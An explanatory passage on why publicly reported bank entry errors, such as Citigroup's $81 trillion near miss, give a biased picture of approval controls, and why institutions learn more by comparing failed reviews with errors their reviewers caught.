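Suppose one bank makes 1,000 serious entry errors in a decade and its reviewers catch 99% of them. Another makes 20 and its reviewers catch half. Each bank lets ten errors through, so a news reader would see the same record at both. To tell them apart, the reader would also need to know how many errors the reviewers caught.

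Errors that get past approval may stay private if someone catches them before money is lost. Citigroup reported the $81 trillion credit to two American regulators as a "near miss", according to CNBC's *Another 'near miss'* (2025), but the public learned of it only ten months later, when the Financial Times obtained the details. The newspaper also reported that the bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal document. For most of these, there is no public account of who approved what.

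Errors involving enormous sums are also more likely to be publicised. A delisting date that is wrong by a month may cost a few clients some money and never appear in a newspaper, even if such mistakes are far more common. Three of the cases here come from Citigroup. Regulators and journalists have watched the bank closely, and the Revlon lawsuit put its procedures before a court, so the number of cases does not show that its approvals are worse than other banks'.

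The features that failed cases share are hard to interpret for the same reason. In many of these cases, approvers relied on a screen that repeated the original entry. If nearly every bank uses such screens, they will appear in most failures even if they work reasonably well. Comparing failures with caught errors would be more informative, and an institution can do this with its own records if staff write down how they noticed each error they stopped. If staff caught most errors by reading the source notice and few by using the approval screen, the institution would have a good reason to show every reviewer the notice.
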